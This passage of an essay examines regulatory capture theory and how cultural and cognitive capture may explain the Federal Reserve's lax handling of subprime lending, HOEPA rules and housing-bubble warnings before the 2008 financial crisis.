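# Cultural and cognitive capture of financial regulators before the 2008 crisis, and what it implies for AI regulators

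## Regulatory capture without bribes, and who supervised American finance before 2008

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1950s, and economists gave it its best-known form in the 1970s. It became widely used again after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when banks and other firms in the United States suffered huge losses on mortgage lending that federal agencies could have done more to restrain. The agencies had often judged the risks much as the banks did. There is little evidence that bribes or orders explain this, and many officials seem to have believed they were serving the public. Scholars disagree about whether a regulator who sincerely comes to think like the industry counts as captured. The dispute also matters for artificial intelligence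 (AI), because public bodies depend on AI developers for much of what they know about the risks.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter definition

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. He treated regulation as something that politicians sell and industries buy. The state can compel people, which no company can do, and an industry may want that power to obtain a subsidy, keep out new competitors, handicap rival products or fix prices. In return, it offers votes and resources such as campaign money. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that licensed airlines, which had not admitted a new trunk line since its creation in 1938. He also cited Texas and Louisiana, which in the early 1930s let a truck carry 14,000 pounds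 if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railways.

Voters put up with this because the cost to each of them is too small to be worth learning about, let alone organising against. Each member of a small group of producers has far more at stake. ProMarket (2021), an online magazine about markets and politics, traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson. Stigler accepted that industries sometimes lose, and gave heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards as examples of burdens the state had imposed on an industry. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article.

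The theory describes what scholars now call material capture, which works through self-interest. Bribery is the crudest form. Capture can also occur when an official hopes for a job in the industry, when an agency depends on fees from the firms it oversees, or when a legislator who has taken the industry's donations pressures the agency.

Capture is hard to prove. Stigler advised researchers to infer a law's purpose from its effects, by looking at who gained and who lost. But almost every regulation benefits somebody, so a search for winners will almost always find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, take up this objection, which the economist Roger Noll had raised in 1989, and set a stricter standard. Anyone who alleges capture should first give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could refute, then show that policy moved away from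 that interest and toward the industry's. The last and hardest step is to show more than a motive, with evidence that the industry deliberately worked to shift the policy and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they consider false diagnosis the more common mistake at present.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new agency and policy. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains from having it. The difference matters for the remedy, since Stigler's followers tended to call for deregulation once they found capture. That advice would have been odd in finance. Stigler worried about rules that kept competitors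 out, whereas the complaint after 2008 was about what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which agencies relax their rules or fail to enforce them.

Few cases, if any, clearly pass the test. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Philip Wallach's review of the book, notes that the book's editors offer the Civil Aeronautics Board as the closest thing to a proven case but doubt even that one in the same footnote. Judge Richard Posner, another contributor, wonders whether the term should be retired. Wallach himself objects to how people use it, because it lets critics accuse officials of bad faith while appearing to practise neutral social science, without having to show why the policy was wrong.

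### A poor fit for finance

The complaint has some merit when applied to the financial agencies. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over her credit card late fees, which she said broke California law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. This mattered because federal law subjected a national bank's interest charges only to the law of the state where it was located, and Citibank had put its card business in South Dakota, whose rules suited it. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, while fifteen states, the American Bankers Association and the OCC backed Citibank. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled for the bank and deferred to the OCC's reading.

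The legal scholar James Kwak opens *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) with this story. He thinks capture in the strict sense is hard to establish even here, although the regulator seems to have done a bank a favour. Obeying fifty sets of fee rules raises a bank's costs, which its borrowers may end up paying. A bank that can charge late fees has less need to raise the interest rate for everyone. And the OCC may have reached its view simply by interpreting the statute.

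Kwak finds the same difficulty across two decades of financial deregulation. A sound policy can turn out badly, so the crisis alone does not prove that the policies before it were unsound, though he is highly sceptical that it was a once-in-a-century accident. More important, reasonable people could disagree at the time, because there were plausible arguments that freer markets would put capital to better use and make credit cheaper and easier to get. These points fall well short of clearing the officials, who heard objections and overrode them. When the OCC proposed in 2003 to free national banks from more state laws, it received over 2,700 comment letters, and the vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the plan. The agency changed some details but kept the core. Kwak also considers agencies' failures to enforce their own rules much harder to defend.

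The law also directed some agencies to favour banks. Lawrence Baxter, a Duke law professor and former executive of the bank Wachovia, notes in *Understanding Regulatory Capture* that the government founded the OCC in 1863 to create and spread a system of national banks, and that promoting those banks remains part of its implicit mandate. An OCC official who helps them may only be doing the job. Large banks also perform public functions. They transmit the central bank's monetary policy and deal in government debt, and in 2008 they took over failing rivals that the government lacked the means to wind up. It is hard to imagine supervising such firms without constant contact, and Baxter thinks some degree of capture is inevitable and perhaps even desirable.

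Baxter adds that the agencies often fought one another, for example over which securities should count as bank capital, so no part of the industry could easily have captured them all. This is a good argument against the claim that Wall Street owned the government outright. It is weaker against the possibility that the agencies shared an assumption, since people can argue over details for years without examining a premise they all accept.

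### How officials come to share an industry's view

A shared premise needs a different explanation from a bribe. The economist Willem Buiter offered one, "cognitive regulatory capture", in August 2008 at the Kansas City Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium, while attacking the central bank's conduct since the panic began. In the passage Kwak quotes, Buiter describes officials "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the industry they are meant to regulate. Under cognitive capture, regulators adopt the industry's models and concepts, and with them its sense of what counts as a danger.

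Kwak's own term, cultural capture, refers to social influence on regulators through their group identity, regard for status and personal relationships. Cultural and cognitive capture often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A supervisor might adopt a bank's risk model because she admired the bankers, or because her agency had no other model to use. She would be using the same model either way, but it would be cultural capture only if she adopted it out of admiration.

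The second supervisor's difficulty is closer to what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure* (2010), where parties use information to control, or at least dominate, a regulator's decisions. They can do this by withholding information, but Wagner is mainly concerned with parties that supply too much. American administrative law gives participants strong incentives to send an agency too much material and does little to make them filter it, so submissions can overwhelm a small staff even when the agency is acting in good faith.

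Kwak's first mechanism is identity. People trust members of their own group more readily than outsiders, and in some experiments they do so even when the groups are assigned at random. Before 2010, no federal agency had protecting bank customers as its primary task, so people rarely became bank regulators in order to protect consumers. They were more likely to see themselves as stewards of an efficient financial system. Staff also moved between the agencies and the industry. From 2009 to mid-2010 alone, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak gives an example from 2010, when the team setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he thought was on the team. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but actually worked for the bank's regulator.

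Status works differently, because people defer to those they look up to whether or not they feel any kinship with them. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and by the 1990s Nobel laureates supported their methods. Kwak's regulatory example is value-at-risk, a statistical estimate of how much a portfolio might lose over a set period at a given level of probability. Banks wanted to use such models to calculate how much of their owners' money they had to put at risk. Regulators who might not follow the mathematics had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new theory that famous economists endorsed but no one had tested in practice. Many people would have gone with the economists. Kwak grants that academic endorsement can be a fair guide to whether a theory is right, so it is hard to tell in this case whether regulators were deferring to status or using good judgement.

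The third mechanism is relationships. People care what their regular contacts think of them and find it harder to act against someone they will meet again next week. Industry can keep up that contact month after month, which consumer groups generally cannot. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and many derivatives, said that probably more than 90 percent of the 475 meetings in the previous five months had been with larger institutions or corporations. The figure measures access and does not show that the meetings changed any rule. Kwak takes it from a newspaper profile that called Gensler a gung-ho regulator.

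Two of the three illustrations also date from after the crisis, so they make the mechanisms believable but don't show that they were at work before it. Kwak recognizes that friendship and deference are as old as government and cannot by themselves explain why regulators became so accommodating in a particular period. He points to new products for which statutes and precedents gave little guidance, growing complexity, a rise in lobbying spending since the 1970s and a widening gap between pay on Wall Street and pay in the agencies.

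From this Kwak concludes that cultural capture should be strong when regulators and the industry's representatives resemble one another and have many social ties, when the industry has high standing and a social purpose that officials can identify with, as mortgage lenders had in the spread of home ownership, and when the issues are technical and it is unclear who gains from which policy. An agency with little capacity to work through such issues will rely more on trust and reputation. Kwak also expects cultural capture to matter more where bribery and similar practices are illegal or under public scrutiny, because an industry will then look for other means of influence. In an interview with ProMarket, he said that the technology industry probably meets the conditions, since it is highly technical and widely regarded as the future. The housing boom had no organised opponents, but he said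 that technology firms often do have them, as when telephone and cable companies fought them over the rules for internet traffic.

Whether any of this amounts to capture depends on how much weight one gives to intent. Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to cultural capture as to every other kind. They count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately worked to bring it about for their own benefit. Kwak concedes that much of what he describes may fall outside this strict definition, and told ProMarket that cultural capture is better seen as an outcome than a strategy. He still calls it capture because it can have the same result, regulation that serves the industry's ends.

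Kwak's larger concession is that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined the outcome. There are always several explanations for why a person holds a belief, he writes, and social influence mostly makes people readier to accept ideas that already have a respectable argument behind them. Kwak (2016) was blunter later, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*: "I completely concede the identification problem." The same post presents what he considered a rare glimpse of cultural capture, an email from an official of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in its investigation of the bank Goldman Sachs. The email described the people the agency pursues as mostly good people who had done one bad thing, which Kwak took for fellow feeling. He also admitted that he could not judge whether the SEC would have won the broader case that one of its lawyers wanted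 to bring, and a weak case would be an ordinary reason for restraint.

Calling an episode capture settles little, so it is more useful to ask what officials adopted from the industry, how it reached them, and what else could explain their decision. They may have adopted a model, a definition, a forecast, or only a reluctance to interfere. Other explanations are often good ones. A statute may have left the agency little choice, or the agency may have needed the industry's fees. Presidents from Ronald Reagan onward appointed officials who had favoured deregulation long before they arrived in Washington, and academic finance appeared to support them. Some officials were wrong in the same way as many people who had no contact with bankers. The case for cultural or cognitive capture is strongest where these alternatives are weak, especially where officials had contrary evidence and set it aside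 for reasons they had learned from the firms.

### Who supervised whom

Supervision means monitoring individual firms, while regulation means setting the rules they must follow. American agencies usually did both. Jickling and Murphy (2010), in *Who Regulates Whom?*, a guide for members of Congress, describe the federal system as the product of piecemeal responses to successive crises. Five agencies matter most for the years before 2008.

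| Agency | Main firms under its supervision | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve (the Fed) | Companies that own banks (bank holding companies); state-chartered banks that are members of the Fed | Steady growth and low inflation, as the central bank |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | National banks, which hold a federal charter | Soundness of those banks |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | State-chartered banks outside the Fed's membership | Solvency of the fund that insures deposits |
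| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | Thrifts, or savings and loan associations, which specialise in mortgages, and their parent companies | Soundness of the thrifts |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities brokers and dealers; from 2004, whole investment banking groups that opted in | Honest and open securities markets |

A large financial group could answer to several of these agencies at once. The Fed supervised the parent company, the OCC its national bank and the SEC its securities business, while the FDIC insured the deposits. A lender could also change its supervisor by changing its charter. The OCC and the OTS relied largely on fees from the institutions they supervised, so they lost revenue when a bank left. This gave them a financial incentive to be lenient, which is a rival explanation to cultural and cognitive capture wherever either agency yielded to the firms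 it supervised. Independent mortgage companies, which took no deposits, mostly held state licences and had no routine federal examiner.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS, whose responsibility for more than 400 savings and loan holding companies passed to the Federal Reserve in July 2011. The act also gathered consumer protection rules, until then spread across several agencies, in the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

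### Capital, leverage and mortgages

Jickling and Murphy name two traditional components of American bank regulation, deposit insurance and adequate capital. When the government guarantees deposits, depositors have little reason to care whether their bank is reckless, so regulators require the owners to have enough of their own money at stake.

That money is the bank's capital. It is not cash in a vault. It is the part of the bank's funding that nobody can demand back, and it therefore absorbs losses first. A capital requirement sets the minimum share of assets that owners' money must fund. Leverage expresses the same relation the other way up, as total assets divided by capital. Here is a small bank with $100 of loans, in a cautious and a bolder version:

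| | Cautious | Bolder |
|---|---|---|
| Loans (the bank's assets) | $100 | $100 |
| Deposits and other debts | $92 | $96 |
| Owners' capital | $8 | $4 |
| Leverage (assets ÷ capital) | 12.5 | 25 |
| Return to owners on a $1 profit | 12.5% | 25% |
| Capital left if the loans lose 5% of their value | $3 | −$1 |

The bolder bank earns its owners twice the return in a good year, but a $5 loss leaves it with $95 of loans against $96 of debts, so it fails. The cautious bank survives the same loss with $3 of capital. Much of the argument between banks and regulators before 2008 was about which of the two a bank should resemble, and who should decide.

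The amount of capital a bank needed depended on how risky its loans appeared to be. Under the international agreement known as Basel I, a mortgage counted as half as risky as a commercial loan, so a bank that needed $8 of capital for $100 of commercial loans needed only $4 for $100 of mortgages. Value-at-risk and similar models were meant to improve on this crude rule. Whoever estimates the risk therefore largely determines how much capital a bank must hold, and if the estimate is too low, the bank looks efficient until it suffers losses.

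Securitisation let lenders make more loans with the same capital. A lender pools its mortgages and sells them to a separate legal entity, which raises the money by selling securities to investors and passes the borrowers' monthly payments on to those investors. If the lender in the example sells its $100 of mortgages and lends out the proceeds, it has made $200 of loans on the same capital. The investors now bear the risk on the first $100, so the lender has less reason to check whether those borrowers can pay. Banks also bought or kept many of these securities themselves. According to Kwak, all four banking agencies relaxed the capital requirements for these products, which let banks expand the business without setting much capital aside.

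Subprime mortgages, which are loans at higher interest rates to people with weak credit records, supplied a growing part of this trade. Many began with a low rate that rose sharply after two or three years. Borrowers who could not afford the higher payment could refinance as long as their house had gained value, and for several years house prices rose. Once prices stopped rising, these borrowers could no longer refinance, defaults climbed, and every leveraged firm that held the securities took losses. Many of the lenders that made these loans were mortgage companies rather than banks, and some of those were subsidiaries of bank holding companies, which put them under the Fed's authority.

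## The Federal Reserve and abusive mortgage lending, 1994 to 2008

The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 (HOEPA) let the Fed write rules for every mortgage lender in the country, including independent companies it did not supervise. The Fed made little use of this power until July 2008, after the subprime market had collapsed. For years it also chose not to examine the mortgage companies that banking groups owned.

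### What the 1994 act allowed

In the early 1990s Congress heard complaints about lenders who sought out people with valuable houses and small incomes. Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024) recounts that some of the borrowers were elderly and needed a major repair such as a new roof. Lenders often checked only the value of the house, not whether the borrower could afford the payments. Borrowers who refinanced to avoid default paid new fees, which further reduced their home equity.

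HOEPA gave automatic protection to people who took out the most expensive loans. A refinancing or home improvement loan counted as high-cost if its interest rate was more than 10 percentage points above the yield on a comparable Treasury security, or if its up-front charges exceeded 8 percent of the loan or $400, whichever was greater. Loans to buy a home were exempt. Lenders making high-cost loans had to give borrowers special disclosures three days before they signed, including a warning that they could lose their homes. The act also banned some risky terms and lending without regard to the borrower's ability to repay.

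The act also gave the Fed a much broader power with no price threshold. The Fed "shall prohibit" practices connected with any mortgage if it found them unfair, deceptive or designed to evade the act. For refinancings, it also had to prohibit practices it found abusive or against the borrower's interest. *Neglect and Inaction*, a critique by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, treats this as a command from Congress. The wording is mandatory, but it left the Fed to decide which practices were unfair.

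The Fed's lending rules applied to all lenders, but the Fed enforced them only at state-chartered member banks and their subsidiaries, according to *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Other agencies enforced the rules at other lenders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced them at mortgage companies that were not banks. It could take a lender to court but did not send in examiners as a bank supervisor does.

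### The lenders that the Fed chose not to examine

Large banking groups often kept their subprime business in separate subsidiaries, such as Citigroup's CitiFinancial. The Fed supervised the parent companies and could have examined these subsidiaries. On January 12, 1998, its Board of Governors adopted a policy of not routinely examining them for compliance with consumer law and not investigating consumers' complaints about them. The Board said this had been its practice all along.

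The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 1999 that the Fed begin fair lending examinations at these subsidiaries. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, replied that the Fed had recently studied the matter at length, according to *Fed — Big Talk, Little Action*, an American Banker article critical of the Fed.

Edward Gramlich, an economist who joined the Board in 1997, took up the cause inside the Fed. He led the Board's consumer committee for most of his eight years there and, in the Federal Reserve's *Interview with Edward M. Gramlich* (2007), admitted to a lasting distaste for banking. Around 2000 he proposed to Greenspan that the Fed use its discretionary authority to examine subprime lenders more closely, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in The American Prospect's *Ask Uncle Alan*. The Fed's consumer staff suggested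 a pilot programme of examinations at about the same time. Greenspan objected, and Gramlich, who had little support on the Board, did not press the point. He recalled that most of his other consumer measures got past Greenspan, often with the help of the Fed's general counsel, whom the chairman trusted more than he trusted Gramlich.

*Credit Expansion*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 final report, gives the reasons for the refusal. Sandra Braunstein, then on the consumer staff, said that Greenspan and other officials feared examinations would put the subsidiaries at a disadvantage against independent mortgage companies that the Fed could not examine. Greenspan told the commission that the Fed lacked the resources for examinations, and that a partial examination was dangerous because a lender could present it to customers as a seal of approval.

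The competitive worry was real, since business can move to lenders that no one examines. But banks were examined and competed with the same independent companies, and no one proposed to stop examining banks. HOEPA's rules also applied equally to all these lenders, so examiners would mostly have checked that the subsidiaries met duties their rivals already had. Greenspan's point about the seal of approval is a better argument against superficial examinations than against thorough ones.

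The Fed's investigation of CitiFinancial suggests what examiners might have found. In 2000 Citigroup bought Associates First Capital, then the second-largest subprime lender, and folded it into CitiFinancial. When Citigroup next applied to buy a bank, the New York Fed used the occasion to investigate CitiFinancial's lending. The Fed eventually accused the company of turning unsecured personal loans into loans secured by borrowers' homes without properly assessing whether the borrowers could repay. It fined the company for this, for other violations, and for impeding the investigation. The Fed could therefore investigate such a company when it wanted to, although in this case it did so only after a merger application.

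It is harder to say how much routine examinations would have achieved. Gramlich, their main advocate, thought bank affiliates were not the big problem, because independent companies beyond the Fed's supervision made more than half of subprime loans. He considered senators who blamed everything on the Fed "off base". Federal Reserve figures put the independents' share of high-cost first mortgages in 2006 at 45 percent. The law professor Patricia McCoy (2009) told the Senate that banks, thrifts and their affiliates made about 54 percent of higher-priced home loans that year. Many of these lenders were banks and thrifts that other agencies supervised, so the Fed's examiners would have reached less than 54 percent of the loans. A rule under HOEPA, however, would have covered all lenders.

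### The rules of 2001 and 2008

In July 2000 the Federal Reserve (2000) announced hearings on how it might use its rule-writing power to curb predatory lending "while preserving access to credit" for people with imperfect credit records. A joint report by the Treasury and the Department of Housing and Urban Development had just recommended action, including steps for the Fed to take. After the hearings, the Fed's staff proposed to bar lenders from making any mortgage based solely on the value of the house, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. Lenders would also have had to document income and debts on high-cost loans. A separate proposal dealt with deceptive practices, such as having borrowers sign blank documents.

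Fed officials rejected both. Scott Alvarez, later the Fed's general counsel, told the commission that officials had worried a broad rule would stop some legitimate lending, while a detailed one would be easy to get around. In December 2001 the Board adopted a narrower rule. It lowered the interest rate threshold for most HOEPA loans from 10 points to 8, the lowest the law allowed. It also banned some repeated refinancing of high-cost loans and counted the price of optional credit insurance towards the threshold for fees. Lenders had been charging for this insurance in a single large upfront payment, and many borrowers who paid off their loans early struggled to recover it.

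| | Loans affected | Duty to consider ability to repay |
|---|---|---|
| HOEPA, 1994 | Refinancings and home improvement loans above the price thresholds | Yes |
| Staff proposal after the 2000 hearings (rejected) | All mortgages | Yes, with stricter proof for high-cost loans |
| Rule of December 2001 | As in 1994, with a lower rate threshold and a wider count of fees | Yes, for these loans only |
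| Rule of July 2008 | "Higher-priced" loans, meant to include virtually all subprime loans | Yes, and the lender must verify income and assets |

The Fed's economists expected the lower rate threshold to raise the share of subprime first mortgages covered by HOEPA from 9 percent to 26 percent, and the change on credit insurance to raise it to 38 percent. Gramlich gave the same 9 and 26 percent figures at a seminar reported in National Mortgage News' *Gramlich Explains Fed HOEPA Move*, where the Georgetown researcher Michael Staten thought coverage might reach 42 percent. Actual coverage was about 1 percent, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff, who took the figure from Gramlich's later work. Federal Reserve History, using a different base, reports that even at the peak in 2005 HOEPA covered only about 36,000 loans, less than half of 1 percent of that year's refinancings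 and home improvement loans.

The forecast failed mainly because lenders changed their terms. If Treasury securities paid 5 percent, the new threshold was 13 percent, and a lender that had charged 14 could charge 12.9 and stay outside the act. Gramlich recalled that banks cut their rates by two points to do this. Their customers paid less but did not get HOEPA's other protections. Lenders also largely stopped selling single-payment credit insurance, which Gramlich called a striking success. The 1 percent figure therefore somewhat understates the rule's benefit, since borrowers whose loans came without the insurance no longer needed protection from it. But the rule did almost nothing to curb lending to people who could not repay. By 2005 subprime loans were about a fifth of new mortgages, and most fell below the thresholds.

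The Fed reversed course under Ben Bernanke, who succeeded Greenspan in 2006. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee pressed it in April 2007 to use HOEPA, and that summer lenders' trade associations asked it to confine any new rules to the subprime market, as Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside the CFPB* (2007) reported. Consumer advocates wanted broader rules. In July 2007 the Fed began a pilot programme of examinations at nonbank subsidiaries, and in September 2009 it announced a regular programme (Federal Reserve, 2009).

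The main protections in the July 2008 rule applied to the subprime market. Lenders had to consider whether the borrower could repay, verify income and assets, and set up accounts to cover property tax and insurance. The rule also banned penalties for early repayment on loans whose payments could change in the first four years. A few provisions covered mortgages generally, such as a ban on pressing appraisers to misstate a home's value. The rule took effect in October 2009.

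The Fed wrote this rule under the same 1994 act and avoided its earlier drafting problem by applying a few specific duties to a broad category of loans defined by price. It could probably have done much the same in 2001. However, the fear of cutting off credit mattered less in 2008 because investors had already stopped buying subprime loans. Bernanke had once thought HOEPA far from ideal for the purpose, but Federal Reserve History quotes his later judgement that it was "probably the best method then available".

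### The ideas the Fed shared with lenders

Throughout its work on HOEPA, the Fed feared that rules would cut off credit. Fed governor Lawrence Lindsey told Congress in 1993 that the bill might discourage lending. In 2001 the Board said it wanted to curb abuse without unduly interfering with the flow of credit or unnecessarily burdening lenders. Even Gramlich said that the Fed wanted to encourage the growth of the subprime market while stopping its abuses. Lenders had an obvious interest in this view, but it did not come only from them. The Senate committee behind HOEPA had called its own prohibitions an imprecise tool, and for years the main complaint in poor neighbourhoods had been that banks would not lend there at all.

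Alvarez told the commission that the mindset of the 1990s and early 2000s had been that "the market should take care of policing" unless someone had already identified a problem. This was an especially poor assumption about subprime lending, because securitisation left lenders with little at stake and many borrowers did not understand what they had signed. Two Fed economists found that more than half of borrowers with adjustable-rate mortgages underestimated how high their rates could go.

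Greenspan's idea that an examination implies a guarantee does not seem to have come from lenders, who might have welcomed such a guarantee. The argument about a level playing field is closer to the industry's outlook, because it is mainly about fairness between competing lenders rather than the treatment of their customers.

The Fed did hear from consumer groups. In 2000, Norma Garcia of Consumers Union testified, urging the Fed to use its rulemaking power against lending that had stripped people of their homes (Garcia, 2000, *CU’s History against Predatory Lending Practices*). Consumer groups also had seats on the Fed's Consumer Advisory Council. From 1999, Chicago groups presented research showing that Wells Fargo and Citigroup had subprime businesses that lent largely in black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in History News Network's *Unfolding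 of Subprime Lending Crisis*.

McCoy, who served on the council, told the commission that Fed officials dismissed problems unless someone could prove they were widespread and threatened the financial system. Margot Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center recalled asking at a Fed meeting how many anecdotes it would take to make the problem real. Officials had some grounds for caution, since the GAO reported in 2004 that no comprehensive data on predatory lending existed. But the Fed had helped create this gap through its policy of not examining the subsidiaries or investigating complaints about them.

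The Fed also set out to collect better data over the industry's objections, which is the best evidence against a simple story of capture. In 2002 it required lenders to report the prices of their more expensive loans, partly to show whether black and Hispanic borrowers paid more. About 30 bankers came to see Gramlich in December 2003, shortly before the requirement took effect, and told him that he could not be serious. He replied that the proposal had been out for comment for two years, and the Fed went ahead. In 2001 the Fed and the other banking agencies had also told banks with large subprime programmes to hold one and a half to three times as much capital against those loans as against similar ordinary ones. The Fed therefore recognised that subprime loans could endanger banks well before it acted to protect borrowers.

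Griffith Garwood, who ran the Fed's consumer division from 1982 to 1998, described some of the conditions behind this in the Federal Reserve's *Interview with Griffith L. Garwood* (2007). Consumer protection was always a sideline at the Fed. Congress had given it the job in 1968 partly because businesses thought the Fed would listen to them more carefully than the FTC would. Firms had more resources for the technical work of commenting on rules, and Board members tended to come from a narrow part of society, far removed from low-income borrowers. Kwak expects cultural capture in similar conditions. Garwood also said he never saw anything improper in 30 years.

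### Ideology, staff, law and home ownership

Greenspan's own beliefs explain a good deal of the Fed's inaction. Kwak's *Incentives and Ideology* (2014) quotes him saying in 2003 that private regulation generally restrains excessive risk-taking far better than government does. If he held such views before he became chairman, contact with bankers while in office could have reinforced them but did not create them. Keith Hennessey, a member of the commission, asked in his *Dissenting Statement* (2011) how American politics or Greenspan's ideology could explain the failure of banks across Europe. This is a fair objection to blaming the whole crisis on Greenspan, but it has no bearing on why the Fed declined to examine CitiFinancial. His ideology explains the narrow rule of 2001 less well, since Gramlich and Bernanke, who were more willing to regulate, shared many of the worries about a broader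 one.

A shortage of staff is a less convincing explanation. The Fed funds itself with the interest on its Treasury bonds, so Greenspan did not need to ask Congress for money to hire examiners. In 2005 the regional Reserve Banks employed about 2,500 people in supervision. Few of them may have known consumer law, but a pilot programme would not have needed many who did.

The law left some doubt about whether the Fed could examine nonbank subsidiaries for compliance with consumer protection statutes. It could examine them for compliance with laws that it had specific jurisdiction to enforce, but the consumer protection statutes did not expressly give it enforcement authority over these companies. Kwak argues that the decision not to examine them seems to contradict HOEPA's intent, because the act defines its scope by the type of loan and not by the type of lender. But that scope only determines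 which lenders had to obey the rules, so Kwak's argument is stronger as a criticism of the narrow rules than of the failure to examine. The legal doubt did not prevent the Fed from beginning examinations in 2007, three years before the Dodd-Frank Act changed the law.

Both parties strongly supported home ownership, and Greenspan defended the new loan products on the ground that they served this national policy. This support may well have made officials reluctant to restrict loans to first-time buyers, as the staff's proposal on ability to repay could have done. It does much less to explain their caution about refinancing, because the people whose complaints led to HOEPA were already homeowners, and abusive refinancing put them at risk of losing their homes.

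None of these explanations fully fits both decisions, but together they leave only a limited role for cultural capture. There is some sign of direct lobbying. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Broader HOEPA Reg Under Discussion at Federal Reserve* (2001) reported in April that industry complaints had apparently led some staff to reconsider the lower thresholds. But the Board lowered the rate threshold anyway, so this falls short of the proof Carpenter and Moss require. It is more telling that officials treated the cost of restricting credit as a serious risk even though they could not measure it, while they expected people who reported abuse to prove it was widespread. This double standard benefited lenders, whether or not officials learned it from them.

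### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 moved the Fed's HOEPA powers to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), whose primary task is to protect lenders' customers. Garwood had been sceptical about giving this work to a central bank, and even Greenspan said in 2009 that creating a consumer agency was "probably the right decision", as the Columbia Journalism Review noted. Congress also extended HOEPA to home-purchase loans and let the bureau examine nonbank mortgage lenders, which closed the gap that had worried Gramlich. The bureau gets its money from the Fed, so it does not depend on lenders' fees or annual votes in Congress.

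This design protected the bureau from the conflict of priorities at the Fed, but not from a president who opposed its work. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director under President Donald Trump, ordered staff by email to stop all supervision and examination. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw each year from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The administration also tried to dismiss most of the staff, and litigation over the dismissals continued into 2026.

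## How the Federal Reserve's policy committee read the housing boom

While the Fed's consumer staff argued over abusive loans, its most senior officials discussed house prices in meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates. The committee consists of the Fed's governors in Washington and the presidents of its twelve regional banks, and it meets eight times a year. All the presidents speak at meetings, but only five vote at a time. The Fed publishes the transcripts after five years, so researchers can see how these officials interpreted the boom as it happened.

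Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015), in *What Were They Thinking*, counted how often certain terms came up at the committee's meetings from 2003 to 2007. Words related to inflation usually appeared hundreds of times in a meeting, and those related to growth almost as often. Subprime mortgages and the new securities built on them rarely came up before 2007. The Fed published more than a thousand documents a year, but only about two to four a year touched on securitisation or subprime loans from 2002 to 2004, and five to seven a year in 2005 and 2006. In 2007, more than 40 dealt with subprime lending.

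Golub and colleagues acknowledge that a committee setting interest rates will naturally talk about inflation, so these counts do not prove neglect. But the Fed was also responsible for financial stability and employed around 500 economists. The transcripts are more informative than the counts because they show that several officials raised the danger and that the discussion moved on.

### The meeting of June 2005

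In June 2005, as the press grew more worried about a bubble, the committee held its longest discussion of housing before the crisis. Five staff members opened with reports that disagreed. Joshua Gallin, an economist at the Board, compared house prices with rents. Owners avoid paying rent, so prices that rise much more than rents are a warning sign, and Gallin thought houses might be overvalued by as much as 20 percent. Richard Peach of the New York Fed replied that the rise could reflect "solid fundamentals".

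Andreas Lehnert, also at the Board, thought people were overstating the risks to lenders. Rising prices had given borrowers more equity in their homes, and mortgage insurers had a historically large cushion against losses. This reasoning partly assumed that prices would not fall, since the added equity came from rising prices. A fall of 20 percent would wipe out the equity of everyone who owed more than 80 percent of their home's value.

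The last two reports dealt with policy. Glenn Rudebusch of the San Francisco Fed compared the standard approach, which ignores bubbles, with one that tries to restrain them. He took no side but noted that a bubble could end in a broad financial crisis. His colleague John Williams countered with simulations from FRB/US, the Fed's main model of the American economy.

The committee's members were just as divided. William Poole of St. Louis offered the hypothesis, "just for the hell of it", that property was too cheap. Jack Guynn of Atlanta said his supervisory staff saw the price increases in parts of Florida as "an accident waiting to happen". Edward Gramlich, who had earlier urged closer examination of subprime lenders, spoke of rising foreclosures in poor neighbourhoods.

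Susan Bies, another governor, made the most searching remarks. Adjustable-rate mortgages had gone from 16 to 50 percent of new loans in twelve months, and private firms were securitising many of the unusual ones. These firms divided each pool of mortgages into slices. The bottom slices took the first losses, so investors in the top slice would lose money only if very many borrowers defaulted. Bies asked where market discipline would come in. She said supervisors could clearly object if banks were buying the riskier slices, but in many cases that did not seem to be happening. She asked whether supervisors could fault a bank "for responding to a market need" when it was passing the risk to someone else.

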